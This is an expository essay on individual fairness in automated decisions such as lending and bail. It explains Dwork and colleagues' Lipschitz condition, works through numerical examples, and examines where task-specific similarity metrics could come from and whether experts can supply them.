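# Task-specific similarity metrics for individual fairness, and yes-or-no judgments as an alternative

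## What does individual fairness require, and why does it need a measure of similarity?

Individual fairness is a standard for systems that decide, for example, who gets a loan, a university place, or release before trial. It requires that people who are similar for a task receive similar treatment in that task. In *The Fairness Field Guide*, Carey and Wu (2022) link the idea to Aristotle's notion of justice as consistency. They also compare it to situation testing, a legal practice in which investigators put two similar people, who may belong to different groups, in the same situation and look for a difference in treatment. The mathematical version dates from *Fairness Through Awareness*, in which Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) assumed a similarity metric, a function that assigns every pair of people a distance based on how different they are with respect to the task. They required that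 the difference in how a system treats two people be no greater than the distance between them.

Researchers have argued about the metric ever since. Some doubt that any expert could supply such numbers, and have proposed asking only for yes-or-no judgments about which people deserve equal treatment. The gains and losses from this change depend on how the original definition uses the numbers.

Dwork and colleagues motivate their work with an example from lending. In 2010, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on a tracking network that sorted website visitors into 66 groups by their browsing, location and shopping. Capital One used a visitor's group to choose which credit card to show them. The worry is steering, the illegal practice of guiding members of minorities towards worse credit offers. What should a regulator demand in order to rule out steering without trusting the lender or knowing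 its business?

### Equal rates between groups

An obvious demand is statistical parity, which means equal rates of each outcome across groups. If the lender approves 40% of applicants from one group, it must approve 40% from the other. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) gives a small hiring example in which a model fails this test by accepting 4 of 7 men (57%) but 2 of 5 women (40%). The test requires only a list of decisions and each person's group. Deleting race or sex from the data rarely prevents discrimination, because an address or a shopping history can stand in for either. Under parity, a person's outcome carries no information about their group, whatever data the lender used.

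Dwork and colleagues nonetheless reject parity as a definition of fairness, citing three cases in which the rates match but individuals still fare badly.

"Fairness Through Awareness" uses the term "reduced utility" for one way that selecting equal shares of two groups can fail. Suppose the culture of a minority steers its most talented students into science and engineering and its less talented students into finance, while the rest of the population does the reverse. An employer who wants talent but doesn't know about this difference selects people with a background in economics. The employer can select the same share of each group and still end up with the less talented members of the minority. Ignoring group membership caused this mistake, so ignoring it more thoroughly would not fix it.

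The self-fulfilling prophecy is worse. A lender that would rather not deal with a group approves the required share of its applicants but picks the ones least likely to repay. It can then use their defaults as evidence for refusing the group later. A lender can also create this bad record without malice, by choosing applicants from one group at random while screening the other group carefully. Makhlouf and colleagues call this the "laziness" of parity. Dwork and colleagues mention a variant that apparently occurs in hiring, where auditors check that firms interview enough minority candidates but pay less attention to whether the firms invited the strong ones.

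Subset targeting exploits the gap between parity for a group as a whole, which does not guarantee parity within parts of it, and fair treatment of its members. An advertiser can show a product to group members who probably want it and to an equal share of outsiders who almost certainly don't. Both groups see the ad at the same rate, but nearly all the clicks come from the first. Conversely, a lender could satisfy parity while showing its best loan only to those members of a minority who have no use for one.

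Parity compares only the groups' approval rates. The lender in these examples can therefore show that it satisfies parity, but it can't justify rejecting a creditworthy applicant when someone just like her from the other group got the loan.

### The Lipschitz condition

Dwork and colleagues treat a decision system as a randomised classifier, a mapping M that assigns each person x a probability distribution Mx over the possible outcomes. The system decides about x by drawing an outcome from Mx. If the only outcomes are approval and refusal, the probability of approval determines Mx.

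Individual fairness also needs a measure of how differently the system treats two people. If their outcomes have probability distributions P and Q, the statistical distance D between P and Q is half the sum, over all outcomes a, of |P(a) − Q(a)|. For an applicant with a 40% chance of approval and another with a 30% chance, the distance is half of 0.1 + 0.1, or 0.1, which is the gap between their chances. With three outcomes (a good loan, a poor loan, refusal), the distributions (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) are 0.2 apart.

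Now write d(x, y) for the distance that the similarity metric gives to x and y. The classifier is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y).

Mathematicians call a bound of this type a Lipschitz condition. If the distance between two applicants is 0, the lender must give them identical chances. If it is 0.1, their chances can differ by at most ten percentage points, and if it is 1, they can differ by any amount. Each distance is therefore the maximum allowed difference in probability, so the metric does more than rank pairs by similarity.

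The condition deals with the self-fulfilling prophecy directly. If a creditworthy applicant from the minority is at distance 0.05 from a creditworthy applicant from the majority, the lender cannot give one of them a 90% chance and the other 20%. The condition prevents subset targeting for the same reason. The reduced-utility case is harder, because the condition protects the talented engineer only if she is close under d to the talented financier from the other culture, and whoever defines d must know enough about both cultures to place her there. The condition also does not guarantee equal rates between groups. Whether rates are similar depends on how far apart the groups as a whole are under d. Dwork and colleagues measure this by the Earthmover distance, the least total distance needed to turn one group's distribution over people into the other's.

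Individual fairness regulates applicants' chances of getting a loan, rather than the decision itself, because a yes-or-no rule leaves no room for small differences in treatment. Under such a rule, the treatment of two people differs by 0 or 1, so any pair at a distance below 1 must get the same decision. A lender that approves every credit score from 650 up gives opposite decisions to applicants at 649 and 650, who are nearly indistinguishable. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, prove a general version of this problem for applicants who can improve their features at a cost. If the score responds strongly enough to changes in the features, a fixed threshold always leaves some pair near the cut-off whose outcomes differ by more than any chosen multiple of their distance. If the institution instead draws the threshold at random, from a distribution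 that isn't concentrated at any one value, it can satisfy the fairness condition.

The condition is also very easy to satisfy. If everyone gets the same distribution over outcomes, D(Mx, My) is 0 for every pair, and no distance is less than 0. Refusing everyone is therefore individually fair, as is approving everyone or tossing the same coin for each person. The condition narrows the set of permissible classifiers but doesn't select one. Dwork and colleagues let the lender choose, among all classifiers that satisfy the Lipschitz condition, the one with the smallest expected loss, where L(x, a) is the lender's loss from giving outcome a to person x.

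This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard methods solve efficiently. The expected loss is a weighted sum of the unknown probabilities, and a constraint such as |p − q| ≤ 0.1 amounts to two linear inequalities. The lender can express any commercial belief through L, but the probabilities must still satisfy every constraint.

### Three applicants

Suppose a lender has three applicants, A, B and C, with d(A, B) = 0.1, d(B, C) = 0.3 and d(A, C) = 0.4. The lender loses 1 for each of A and B it refuses, and 3 if it lends to C. Without a fairness constraint, it approves A and B, refuses C, and loses nothing. This is unfair under the metric because B's and C's chances of approval differ by 1, which is more than the distance of 0.3 between them.

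Let p(A), p(B) and p(C) be the probabilities of approval. The expected loss, summed over the three, is

(1 − p(A)) + (1 − p(B)) + 3p(C).

The distances to C cap p(A) at p(C) + 0.4 and p(B) at p(C) + 0.3, so the expected loss is at least 1.3 + p(C). The lender minimizes it by setting p(C) = 0, p(A) = 0.4 and p(B) = 0.3, which gives an expected loss of 1.3. The gap is then 0.1 between A and B, 0.3 between B and C, and 0.4 between A and C, so all three constraints hold with equality.

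| Lender's choice | p(A) | p(B) | p(C) | Expected loss | Lipschitz condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve A and B only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | violated |
| Approve everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | satisfied |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | satisfied |
| Fair optimum | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.3 | satisfied |

The best fair rule without any randomness is to refuse everyone, at a loss of 2, so probabilities save the lender 0.7 here.

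The fairness condition only bounds differences between people, and the lender's costs determine the general level of approval. This is why A and B can lose most of their chance of a loan while C gains nothing, a result that may look perverse. If lending to C costs 1.5 instead of 3, the same program with the same metric gives approval probabilities of 1, 0.9 and 0.6, at a loss of 1.0, because raising C's probability now adds less to the loss than cutting A's and B's. The condition also doesn't determine who should have the highest probability. Probabilities of 0, 0.1 and 0.4 for A, B and C satisfy every constraint too, though the lender would never choose them because, with C's cost at 3, the loss is 3.1. Dwork and colleagues want this freedom, so that under one metric of creditworthiness, one advertiser may target people with good credit and another may target people with poor credit. Carey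 and Wu consider the approach's lack of a total ranking of candidates a drawback.

Applicants might object to the lottery itself. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (Wu, Chen and Liu, 2022) points out that a randomised classifier may treat the same person differently on two occasions, which conflicts with the intuition behind individual fairness. Similar chances also don't guarantee similar results. If the lender draws separately for A and B, exactly one of them gets a loan 46% of the time (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3), although the distance between them is only 0.1.

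Wu and colleagues analyse one remedy, which is to use a single random threshold for everybody. The lender draws one number r between 0 and 1 and approves each person whose approval probability is at least r. Every applicant keeps her original chance of approval, and applying again under the same r gives the same result. A and B now receive different decisions only when r falls between 0.3 and 0.4, which happens 10% of the time, exactly the distance between them. However, the lender's overall results vary more, and with probability 0.6 it lends to none of the three. The protection also applies only before the draw. If r turns out to be 0.35, A gets a loan and B does not, despite their similarity.

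The choice of D also matters. Statistical distance makes sense only if somebody has scaled d so that very similar people are near 0 and very dissimilar people near 1. Dwork and colleagues offer an alternative that compares probabilities by their ratio, so that the chance of any outcome may differ between x and y by a factor of at most e^d(x, y). This is much harsher on the three applicants. If C has no chance, neither do A and B. Each point of probability for C allows at most 1.49 points for A and 1.35 for B, so the lender gains at most 2.84 from A and B but loses 3 on C. Even though the distances are the same, the lender's best option is now to refuse all three.

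### Distance for the task and distance in the data

Individual fairness needs only some of the properties of a mathematical metric. Dwork and colleagues require only that d is never negative, that d(x, y) equals d(y, x), and that the distance from a person to herself is 0. In mathematics, a metric also obeys the triangle inequality, so going from A to C by way of B is never shorter than going directly. Some of their theorems use that property, but the definition of fairness works without it. Suppose a judge set d(A, C) at 0.9 and kept d(A, B) at 0.1 and d(B, C) at 0.3. The lender's treatment of A and C still could not differ by more than 0.4, because the limits between A and B and between B and C would still apply. The definition also allows two different people to be at distance 0, which a strict metric does not.

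The choice of what d compares matters more. Dwork and colleagues define d on real individuals, not on the possible encodings of individuals in a database. Much of the later work defines it on people's features instead. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, describe the usual condition as requiring that the predictions for two people differ by at most a constant times the distance between their features. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), a review, likewise defines similarity as closeness in non-sensitive features.

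This is convenient because any spreadsheet yields such a distance, but the result depends on choices unrelated to the task. Suppose two loan applicants are aged 30 and 60 and have incomes of $40,000 and $41,000. If income is recorded in dollars, the difference of 1,000 far outweighs the 30-year age gap, but if it is recorded in thousands of dollars, age dominates. Neither distance shows whether the two are equally likely to repay. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) gives a medical example in which a young obese person and an old fit person look different on paper but may be similar for the purpose of predicting a stroke. Zhao and Ng grant that the fairness principle has no practical use until somebody specifies a meaningful basis for comparison. Their constant doesn't help, because it rescales all the distances at once and somebody must choose it too.

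The COMPAS data, used in several experiments on similarity judgments, clearly show the gap between people and their records. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, journalists obtained the scores of all 18,610 people scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 who were assessed before trial and matched them with public criminal records. The two-year follow-up file covers 7,214 people. Among those with no new arrest during those two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk.

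ProPublica's COMPAS data became one of the three most used datasets in fairness research, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), and researchers still use it. For example, *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) uses the defendants' race, sex, age, prior counts and charge degree. But the data has known faults. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found that ProPublica had kept 998 reoffenders whom a consistent two-year cut-off would have excluded, which raised the two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The data also defines recidivism as a new arrest, and arrests depend partly on where the police patrol.

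Bao, Zhou and colleagues, in *It's COMPASlicated*, consider such data a poor benchmark for claims about fairness in the real world. They quote Sandra Mayson, who had worked as a public defender in New Orleans, on how to read a criminal record. Three past arrests told her little about a black man except that he lived in New Orleans, because the police there arrested black men over trivial matters all the time. For a white man, three arrests were a serious warning. A distance computed from the number of prior arrests would be 0 for these two men. They may be far apart for the task of predicting crime, but the arrest counts can't show that. Somebody who knows the city has to judge how similar they are, and the 7,214 defendants in the file form about 26 million pairs.

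## Where did Dwork and colleagues expect the metric to come from?

In 2011, Dwork and colleagues expected the metric to come from outside the company making the decisions. Typically, a regulator would impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it. They wanted the metric to express ground truth, meaning how similar two people really are for the task. Where nobody knows the ground truth, the metric could reflect the best approximation that society had agreed on. It would be public, and people could keep discussing and refining it.

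In lending, the natural candidate for ground truth is each applicant's real chance of repaying. If one applicant's chance is 0.9 and another's is 0.85, they are 0.05 apart. But nobody can observe these chances, because each borrower takes out a particular loan once and either repays it or doesn't. Dwork made the same point in a later lecture. George reports in *Harvard professor tackles algorithms, prediction, and fairness in lecture at Northeastern* that she said statistics can describe broad groups, but no one knows the probability of an event that can't be repeated, such as whether a particular convict will reoffend. Dwork and colleagues had already conceded in the 2011 paper that the metric would most likely be only society's current best approximation.

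Dwork and colleagues cite the political philosopher John Rawls for the idea that the metric should be public and open to revision. Cerbone (2021) explains the connection in *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics*. Rawls imagined members of a society choosing rules together, knowing that the same rules would apply to everyone. If the people an algorithm sorts have all agreed on the metric, they seem to have some reason to accept the results. Cerbone thinks the definition needs a process like this to avoid circularity, since otherwise somebody must already know which similarities matter.

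Dwork and colleagues borrow publicity and revision from Rawls, though, not his principles of justice. One of those principles, the difference principle, permits social and economic inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. The Lipschitz condition does not require this. In the example of the three applicants, A and B lost most of their chance of a loan and C gained nothing. Cerbone leaves open whether computer scientists read Rawls correctly. Dwork and colleagues also do not describe a procedure for reaching agreement, or for choosing between a regulator's metric and a rival one from a civil rights group.

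### Why the lender should not choose it

The metric comes from outside because Dwork and colleagues distrust the company that wants to classify people, which they call the vendor. Moritz Hardt's slides for a talk on their paper describe the vendor as unknown, untrusted and impossible to audit. They therefore give the task of classification to a separate, trusted party, the data owner. In the credit card example, Capital One is the vendor and the tracking network is the data owner. Capital One states its losses, and the network finds the best classifier that the metric permits. The network then draws a category for each visitor, and Capital One decides which card to show to each category.

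Suppose two visitors are at distance 0.1, and the network assigns them to three categories with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). If Capital One shows its best card to the first two categories, the visitors' chances of seeing it are 0.8 and 0.7. Any other way of matching cards to categories, including a random one, also leaves their chances at most 0.1 apart, so nobody has to monitor how Capital One uses the categories.

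This works only if Capital One uses nothing but the category. If it also asks for the visitor's address and considers it, the guarantee no longer covers the final decision. The proposal also shifts the need for trust to a commercial tracking network, which must apply the metric honestly.

A regulator could also use the metric to test an existing classifier. Dwork and colleagues credit this observation to Boaz Barak and add that the test works even when fairness depends on data that the classifier never receives.

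### Are there such metrics already?

Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying the assumption that a metric is available is one of the most challenging parts of their framework. Hardt's slides list who will define metrics among the open problems. Dwork and colleagues argue that institutions already use metrics, openly or not, whenever they classify people. Lenders have credit scores, some colleges combine grades with test results, and advertisers treat buyers of one product in one postcode as similar to buyers of another product elsewhere. Hardt's slides note that risk metrics in finance and insurance are widely used but secret. On this view, much of the task is to get existing metrics published.

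Credit scores are the most familiar example. A FICO score, the most common kind in the United States, runs from 300 to 850, so one could define the distance between two applicants as the difference between their scores divided by 550. If a lender then approves each applicant with probability (score − 300)/550, the difference between any two applicants' chances equals their distance, so the lender satisfies the Lipschitz condition whatever errors the score contains, and the metric can't reveal them. For example, if the score underrates reliable borrowers from one group by 55 points, the metric puts them 0.1 away from equally reliable borrowers from another group, and the condition allows the lender to make their chance of a loan 10 percentage points lower.

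Dwork and colleagues remark in a footnote that a credit score looks more like a measure of quality than of similarity. A credit score places everyone on a single line. It can represent the distances between A, B and C, because 0.1 and 0.3 add up to 0.4, but not three applicants who are each 0.3 from the other two, as might happen if they differ in three unrelated ways.

College admissions formulas also reduce each person to a total, although the weights at least reflect a judgment about how to compare different strengths. Some colleges add points to the SAT scores of disadvantaged students, which amounts to adjusting the metric. Hardt's slides include a more interesting candidate, the economist John Roemer's idea of measuring effort relative to a person's background. Quanta Magazine's *How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair* (2016), an interview with Dwork, describes how it would work in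 admissions. The college groups students by their mother's level of education and then ranks each group by weekly hours of homework. A student who does 8 hours and one who does 20 could both be at the 90th percentile of their groups, and a metric based on percentiles would then put them at distance 0. Roemer argues that a student from a background with little education may not realise that anyone studies for 20 hours. His proposal gives a basis for deciding who is similar to whom, but society would still have to agree on the groups and on homework as the measure of effort.

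The advertising example is the weakest. The tracking network's 66 groups imply a metric that treats members of the same group as alike. One group, "White Picket Fences", contains people aged 25 to 44 with children, some college education and a median household income just over $50,000. But this sorting prompted the worry about steering in the first place. If it became the fairness metric, a lender could show worse credit cards to an entire group and still comply.

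Dwork and colleagues also point to AALIM, a system that helps cardiologists by finding earlier patients who resemble the current one. According to Amir, Beymer and colleagues in *AALIM*, the system compares the shapes of heart traces, extracts the motion of the heart from ultrasound videos, and looks for diagnostic phrases in doctors' reports. It ranks the most similar patients for each type of data, then merges the lists using a voting method.

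The result is a list of neighbours, but the Lipschitz condition requires a distance for every pair. The fifth patient on a list may be very close or quite far away, and a patient missing from the list has no distance. Similarity on such lists needn't be mutual either. The nearest match for a patient with a rare condition may be a typical patient who has hundreds of closer matches. Doctors can also change the matching criteria, which is useful when treating patients but means there is no single standard to publish.

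The tests of AALIM mostly concern diagnosis. Among 1,173 heart patients, the existing records listed 95 with mitral stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, and AALIM flagged 128. A cardiologist who examined 105 of the flagged cases found AALIM right in all but one, while the recorded diagnosis was right in only 54 of 95. The results are impressive evidence that AALIM can read medical records, but they don't show whether patients on the same list should receive the same treatment.

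Dwork and colleagues acknowledged that AALIM did not yet provide the metric they needed, and left extracting one to future work. They hoped it could help ensure that similar patients get similar health care policies, at a time when insurers were experimenting with online data to assess risk. Choosing a patient's policy is a different task from diagnosis. Two patients may need the same heart drug but have very different expected costs to an insurer, so a metric that works well for a cardiologist could be a bad one for the insurer.

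### Building a metric from scratch

When no metric is available, Dwork and colleagues sketch several ways to build one. They think existing machine learning techniques can partly automate measuring the distances between members of the same group. Comparing people from different groups may require human insight and knowledge of the field. In the example of the two cultures, this is because a degree in finance is a consistent sign of more talent within one culture and of less talent within the other.

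They suggest combining the two through metric labelling, a known problem in computer science in which each object receives a label and some labels are closer together than others. Here the objects are members of the minority, and the labels are members of the general population, whose distances from one another a computer has already learned. Suppose a talented financier and a less talented engineer, both from the majority, are 0.6 apart. Someone who knows both cultures matches a talented engineer from the minority to the financier. The minority engineer then takes on all the financier's distances, so she is 0 from the financier and 0.6 from the majority engineer.

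One human judgment thus determines her distance from everyone, so one bad match makes all her distances wrong. Two members of the minority matched to the same person also end up at distance 0 from each other, even if they differ in some way that matters.

Dwork and colleagues also consider letting users of an online service choose from a menu of metrics, each protecting certain attributes. They ask whether it makes sense to apply different metrics to different users. Two users' metrics could disagree about the distance between them. If her metric puts them 0.1 apart and his puts them 0.5 apart, it is unclear which distance should limit how differently the service treats them. Using the smaller one would let her choice restrict how the service treats him.

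Some evidence suggests that people would choose differently. In *I think this is fair* (2025), participants chose among eight fairness measures and a custom option for a credit system. Their choices covered both individual and group fairness, and only six participants used the same choice for every feature they had selected. The study is only indirect evidence about the menu, because participants chose fairness measures rather than similarity metrics, but it suggests that a menu would record disagreements about fairness without settling them.

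The last idea is to ask experts. Suppose there is a right metric d\*, and a panel of experts can give d\*(x, y) for any pair. Their time is expensive, so the aim is to ask about few pairs and estimate the rest. Dwork and colleagues measure the quality of the estimated metric d by its distortion, which is at most C if, for every pair, neither d(x, y)/d\*(x, y) nor d\*(x, y)/d(x, y) exceeds C. A distortion of 1 means every estimate is exact, and a distortion of 2 means the worst estimate is twice or half the true distance.

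For the same three applicants, the experts put A and B 0.1 apart and B and C 0.3 apart, but nobody asks them about A and C. If d\* obeys the triangle inequality, the distance between A and C must lie between 0.2 and 0.4. An estimate of 0.4 is therefore at most twice the true distance, so two questions instead of three are enough to guarantee a distortion of at most 2. If the true distance is 0.25, the distortion is 1.6.

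Distortion counts overestimates and underestimates equally, but they affect different people. If the estimate is 0.4 and the true distance is 0.25, the lender may give A and C chances that are 40 points apart when the right limit is 25. An estimate that is too low restricts the lender more than it should. A cautious regulator could divide every estimate by the distortion factor, so that none exceeds the true distance. But with a factor of 2, a true distance of 0.4 might be estimated at 0.2 and then reduced to 0.1.

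Dwork and colleagues left open how many questions the panel would have to answer, but a simple case shows that the number can be very large. A pool of 1,000 applicants contains 499,500 pairs. If all the pairs are at distance 1 except one pair of near twins at distance 0.01, each answer of "1" rules out only the pair in question as the near twins. If the experts skip a pair, its distance could be 1 or 0.01, and the safest estimate, 0.1, is wrong by a factor of ten either way. To guarantee a distortion below 10, the panel may have to judge every pair. Judging the 26 million pairs in the COMPAS file at a minute each would take one expert more than 200 working years.

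Dwork and colleagues compare the problem to building a spanner, a compact description of a metric that stores only some of its distances. They thought that certain spanner constructions might work here if a fraction of the distances could be arbitrarily wrong. But the wrong distances could include those between near twins, who have the strongest claim to equal treatment. Christina Ilvento, who later worked with Dwork, replaced most of the numerical questions with easier comparisons. The original plan assumes that experts can give numerical distances at all, which critics dispute.

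### What has happened since 2011?

Two years later, Dwork and two of her co-authors tried to learn more from data. In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) describe their method as a step toward learning a distance metric that can find important dimensions of the data for classification. A metric learned this way could be useful, but nobody has agreed to it.

In 2016 Dwork told Quanta Magazine that she didn't think humans could agree on who should be treated similarly to whom, and that she had no idea how to get a good answer from machine learning. She considered the problem much harder than her work on privacy. She still wanted the metric to be public, so that people could argue about it and influence how it evolves, and she expected the first attempts to be wrong. This position is more modest than the 2011 one, because publishing a metric lets people see and challenge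 it but doesn't make it society's agreed view.

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, call the need for a task-specific metric the main practical barrier to adoption. They also show that a regulator may need to look at several metrics together. Suppose the metric for a job advertisement puts two people at distance 0, and the employer always bids to show the advertisement to both. A grocery company uses a different metric, which puts the same two people far apart. It bids for the first person with probability 0.8 and for the second with probability 0.2, and it outbids the employer every time it bids. The first person then sees the job advertisement 20% of the time and the second sees it 80% of the time. Each company complies with its own metric, but the combined system is unfair to the first person.

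Dwork, Ilvento and colleagues (2020) tried a different approach in *Abstracting Fairness*. They suppose that an expert can at least accept or reject a whole classifier, and work out how to extract a crude metric from those verdicts, with every distance either 0 or 1. George reports that Dwork said in the later lecture that the right metric would have to come from a fair system, which doesn't always exist. By then she had turned to another standard, outcome indistinguishability, which is based on whether an auditor can tell a model's predicted world from the real one.

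A search of research papers and talks found no regulator, court, standards body or company that had issued a metric for judging individual fairness. The search did not cover those organisations' own publications, so one may exist. In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) say that the difficulty of obtaining the metric has prevented widespread adoption of individual fairness, even in personalised medicine, where they consider it critical.

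Companies have built similarity models for other purposes. In *Precision population analytics*, IBM researchers describe models of patient similarity for high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes and high blood lipids, using data on about 2.5 million patients. Each model is specific to a disease, which is close to what Dwork and colleagues wanted. But the models are meant to show doctors how well treatments have worked for similar patients, and they don't limit how differently anyone may treat two people. A system by Syeda-Mahmood, Walach and Beymer (2016), two of whom had worked on AALIM, also uses statistics on similar patients, in this case to suggest diagnoses.

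American discrimination law has a numerical test, the four-fifths rule, but Carey and Wu explain that it compares groups' acceptance rates. In the earlier hiring example, the women's rate is 0.70 of the men's, below the threshold of 0.8. An employer can calculate this without deciding whether any two applicants are similar. By contrast, *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024), a guide to choosing fairness measures for practitioners, recommends the approach of Dwork and colleagues only where a distance metric is available.

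Researchers who need a metric for an experiment usually pick one themselves. *Towards Fair Predictions* describes the metric in the Lipschitz condition as "user-specified", which leaves the choice to whoever runs the test. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) acknowledges that the choice requires deep knowledge of the case, but uses straight-line distance between people's features for simplicity. This may sometimes do little harm. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) compared several standard distances and found that the choice had limited effect in a hiring simulation. It mattered more in fraud detection, where one of the distances gave a different result for individual fairness.

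## Can experts say how similar two people are?

The plan to ask a panel of experts for distances assumes that the experts can supply them. Olson and colleagues grant that they could in theory, but Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019) think it is "difficult, if not impossible" for experts to judge how similar two people are, let alone to state a precise metric (*Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*).

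The objection that experts can't say how similar two people are combines four claims. Experts may be unable to write down a formula for similarity. They may be unable to give consistent numbers for particular pairs of people. They may disagree with one another. And for some tasks there may be no correct number, in which case finding better experts won't help. Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A wine critic who can't write a formula for quality can still give a bottle 92 points, and two critics can each be consistent while disagreeing about most bottles.

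### Writing down a formula

Lahoti and colleagues give two examples in which an expert might judge two people to be equal, but it isn't easy to turn what the expert knows into a metric. Successful researchers in machine learning typically collect more citations than successful researchers in programming languages, so a recruiter who knows both fields might consider a highly cited machine learning researcher and a less cited programming language researcher equally deserving. In the second example, American students can take the SAT, an admissions test, several times and report only their best score. Each attempt costs money, and black students score lower on average than white students. An expert on fairness might judge a black student equal to a white student with a slightly higher score.

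The citation example is easier than it looks, because the recruiter could compare each researcher's rank within their own field, much as Roemer proposes ranking students' homework within groups. If 600 citations put one researcher in the top tenth of her field and 2,000 put another in the top tenth of his, a metric based on ranks would place them close together. Lahoti and colleagues themselves use such rankings for people from groups that are hard to compare. The SAT example is harder because the application doesn't show how many times a student took the test. An expert who reads the same application can't supply that missing information, whether she answers with a number or with a yes or no.

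In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher (2021) raises a different obstacle, that a formula depends on moral judgments about which differences should count. He imagines two universities that each use an algorithm to select students who will succeed. At one, the algorithm learns from past decisions to prefer white applicants, and its predictions are accurate because racism at the university and in the job market holds black students back. The other adds points to black applicants' SAT scores because the test may be biased and these students have had less help preparing for it. For each university, somebody could construct a metric under which its decisions are individually fair. The second university's metric would put a white applicant who scored 1400 close to a black applicant who scored 1250.

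An expert can't tell which of these metrics to use just from knowing a lot about admissions. For the same reason, Fleisher doubts that AALIM, the system for finding similar heart patients, could provide a metric for fairness. Someone may still be able to write a formula, but his argument means they would have to decide what is fair first.

### Giving a number for one pair

An expert may be able to judge how similar two people are without having a formula. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, treats fairness as something people can recognise but not necessarily describe. Her method includes real-valued queries, in which a judge gives the distance between two people as a number. She assumes that these queries are possible but demanding, because most people aren't used to producing consistent sets of distances. She adds that staying consistent may become harder with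 more queries.

The triangle inequality means that a judge's answers for A and B and for B and C limit what she can answer for A and C. In a group of 200 people, each pair forms a triangle with each of the 198 others, so the judge's last answer has to fit with 396 earlier ones. Ilvento doesn't test how well people can do this. In her main model, the judge never changes her mind and always answers consistently. A later version allows errors up to a fixed size.

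Psychologists have asked people to rate similarity numerically for decades, though usually for things other than people. In one experiment in Tversky's *Features of Similarity* (1977), 48 people rated the similarity of every pair among 12 vehicles on a scale from 1 to 20. A separate group listed each vehicle's features. The average rating for a pair correlated at 0.68 with the number of features the two vehicles shared. So people can give numbers for pairs, and at least the averages follow a sensible pattern.

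However, these numbers don't always behave like distances. Tversky asked two groups of 77 students to rate the same 21 pairs of countries, with the order within each pair reversed for one group. For example, one group rated how similar the USSR was to Poland, and the other how similar Poland was to the USSR. On average, ratings were higher when the less prominent country came first. Tversky's explanation is that people focus on the thing they are asked about, so the features it doesn't share with the other count for more. A loan officer might likewise say that an unusual applicant is quite similar to a typical borrower, but that the typical borrower is less similar to her. A similarity metric can represent only one of these answers, because d(x, y) must equal d(y, x).

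This asymmetry seems fixable. Tversky expects it to disappear if people are asked how similar two things are to each other, and he considers symmetry a useful approximation in many contexts. A regulator could also ask both how similar A is to B and how similar B is to A, then average the answers.

Tversky's evidence against the triangle inequality is weaker. His example, adapted from the psychologist William James, is that Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are near each other, and Cuba is similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. Tversky didn't test this in an experiment, and he says that such examples don't necessarily refute the inequality. The example also depends on switching from geography to politics. Judges who compare people for a single task have less scope to switch criteria, although a defendant could still resemble one person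 in age and another in criminal record.

I think the more serious difficulty is what the number means.

On Tversky's scale, 20 stands for maximal similarity and 1 for none, but a bank can't tell from a rating of 15 how differently it may treat two applicants. The Lipschitz condition requires a number that limits this difference in treatment. A judge could rank every pair sensibly by similarity and still not know where to set that limit.

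Comparisons may be easier to make than absolute ratings. Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, cite work by the psychologists Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005) as evidence. That work dealt with simple stimuli such as tones, so it applies to loan applicants only by analogy. Alkhathlan, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring "Just Noticeable" Group Fairness in Rankings*, worry that people interpret the same rating scale differently, so they had 224 people choose between two options. However, they were studying the fairness of ranked lists, not the similarity of individuals. Wang and colleagues see an advantage in absolute ratings because institutions may already have them on file.

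*Effort-aware Fairness* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test. In the study, 149 American graduates saw either the yearly arrests of real defendants or the yearly incomes of real households, over four years. For each pair, they rated how different the two were in trend, in total, and overall. The overall ratings correlated more strongly with the trend ratings (0.71 for defendants and 0.79 for households) than with the total ratings (0.50 and 0.65). One participant explained that they chose an answer in between because two cases had very different trends but the same total.

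Participants also gave each person a "fair" risk score. The gaps between these scores correlated more weakly with the same considerations, at 0.42 and 0.50 for trend and 0.21 and 0.25 for totals. People can evidently combine two considerations into one rating of difference. But these participants were not experts, they saw very little about each person, and they rated the trend and the total just before the overall difference, which may have strengthened the correlations. The ratings were also not distances of the kind the Lipschitz condition requires.

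No one seems to have published a study in which experts were asked for numerical distances between people in a decision task. The claim that experts can't give consistent numbers therefore rests on argument and on analogies with countries, vehicles and tones.

### Agreeing with one another

The evidence about disagreement is better, although it too comes from questions other than "how far apart are these two people?" Wang and colleagues recruited 29 people in the United States who said they had served on a jury, then discarded the answers of nine who failed attention checks or finished in under 45 minutes. The remaining 20 each assessed the same 200 defendants from the COMPAS data. They rated on a five-point scale how likely each defendant was to commit another crime within two years, and said whether they would grant bail and how confident they were. Their accuracy averaged 62.4%, close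 to the results of two earlier studies.

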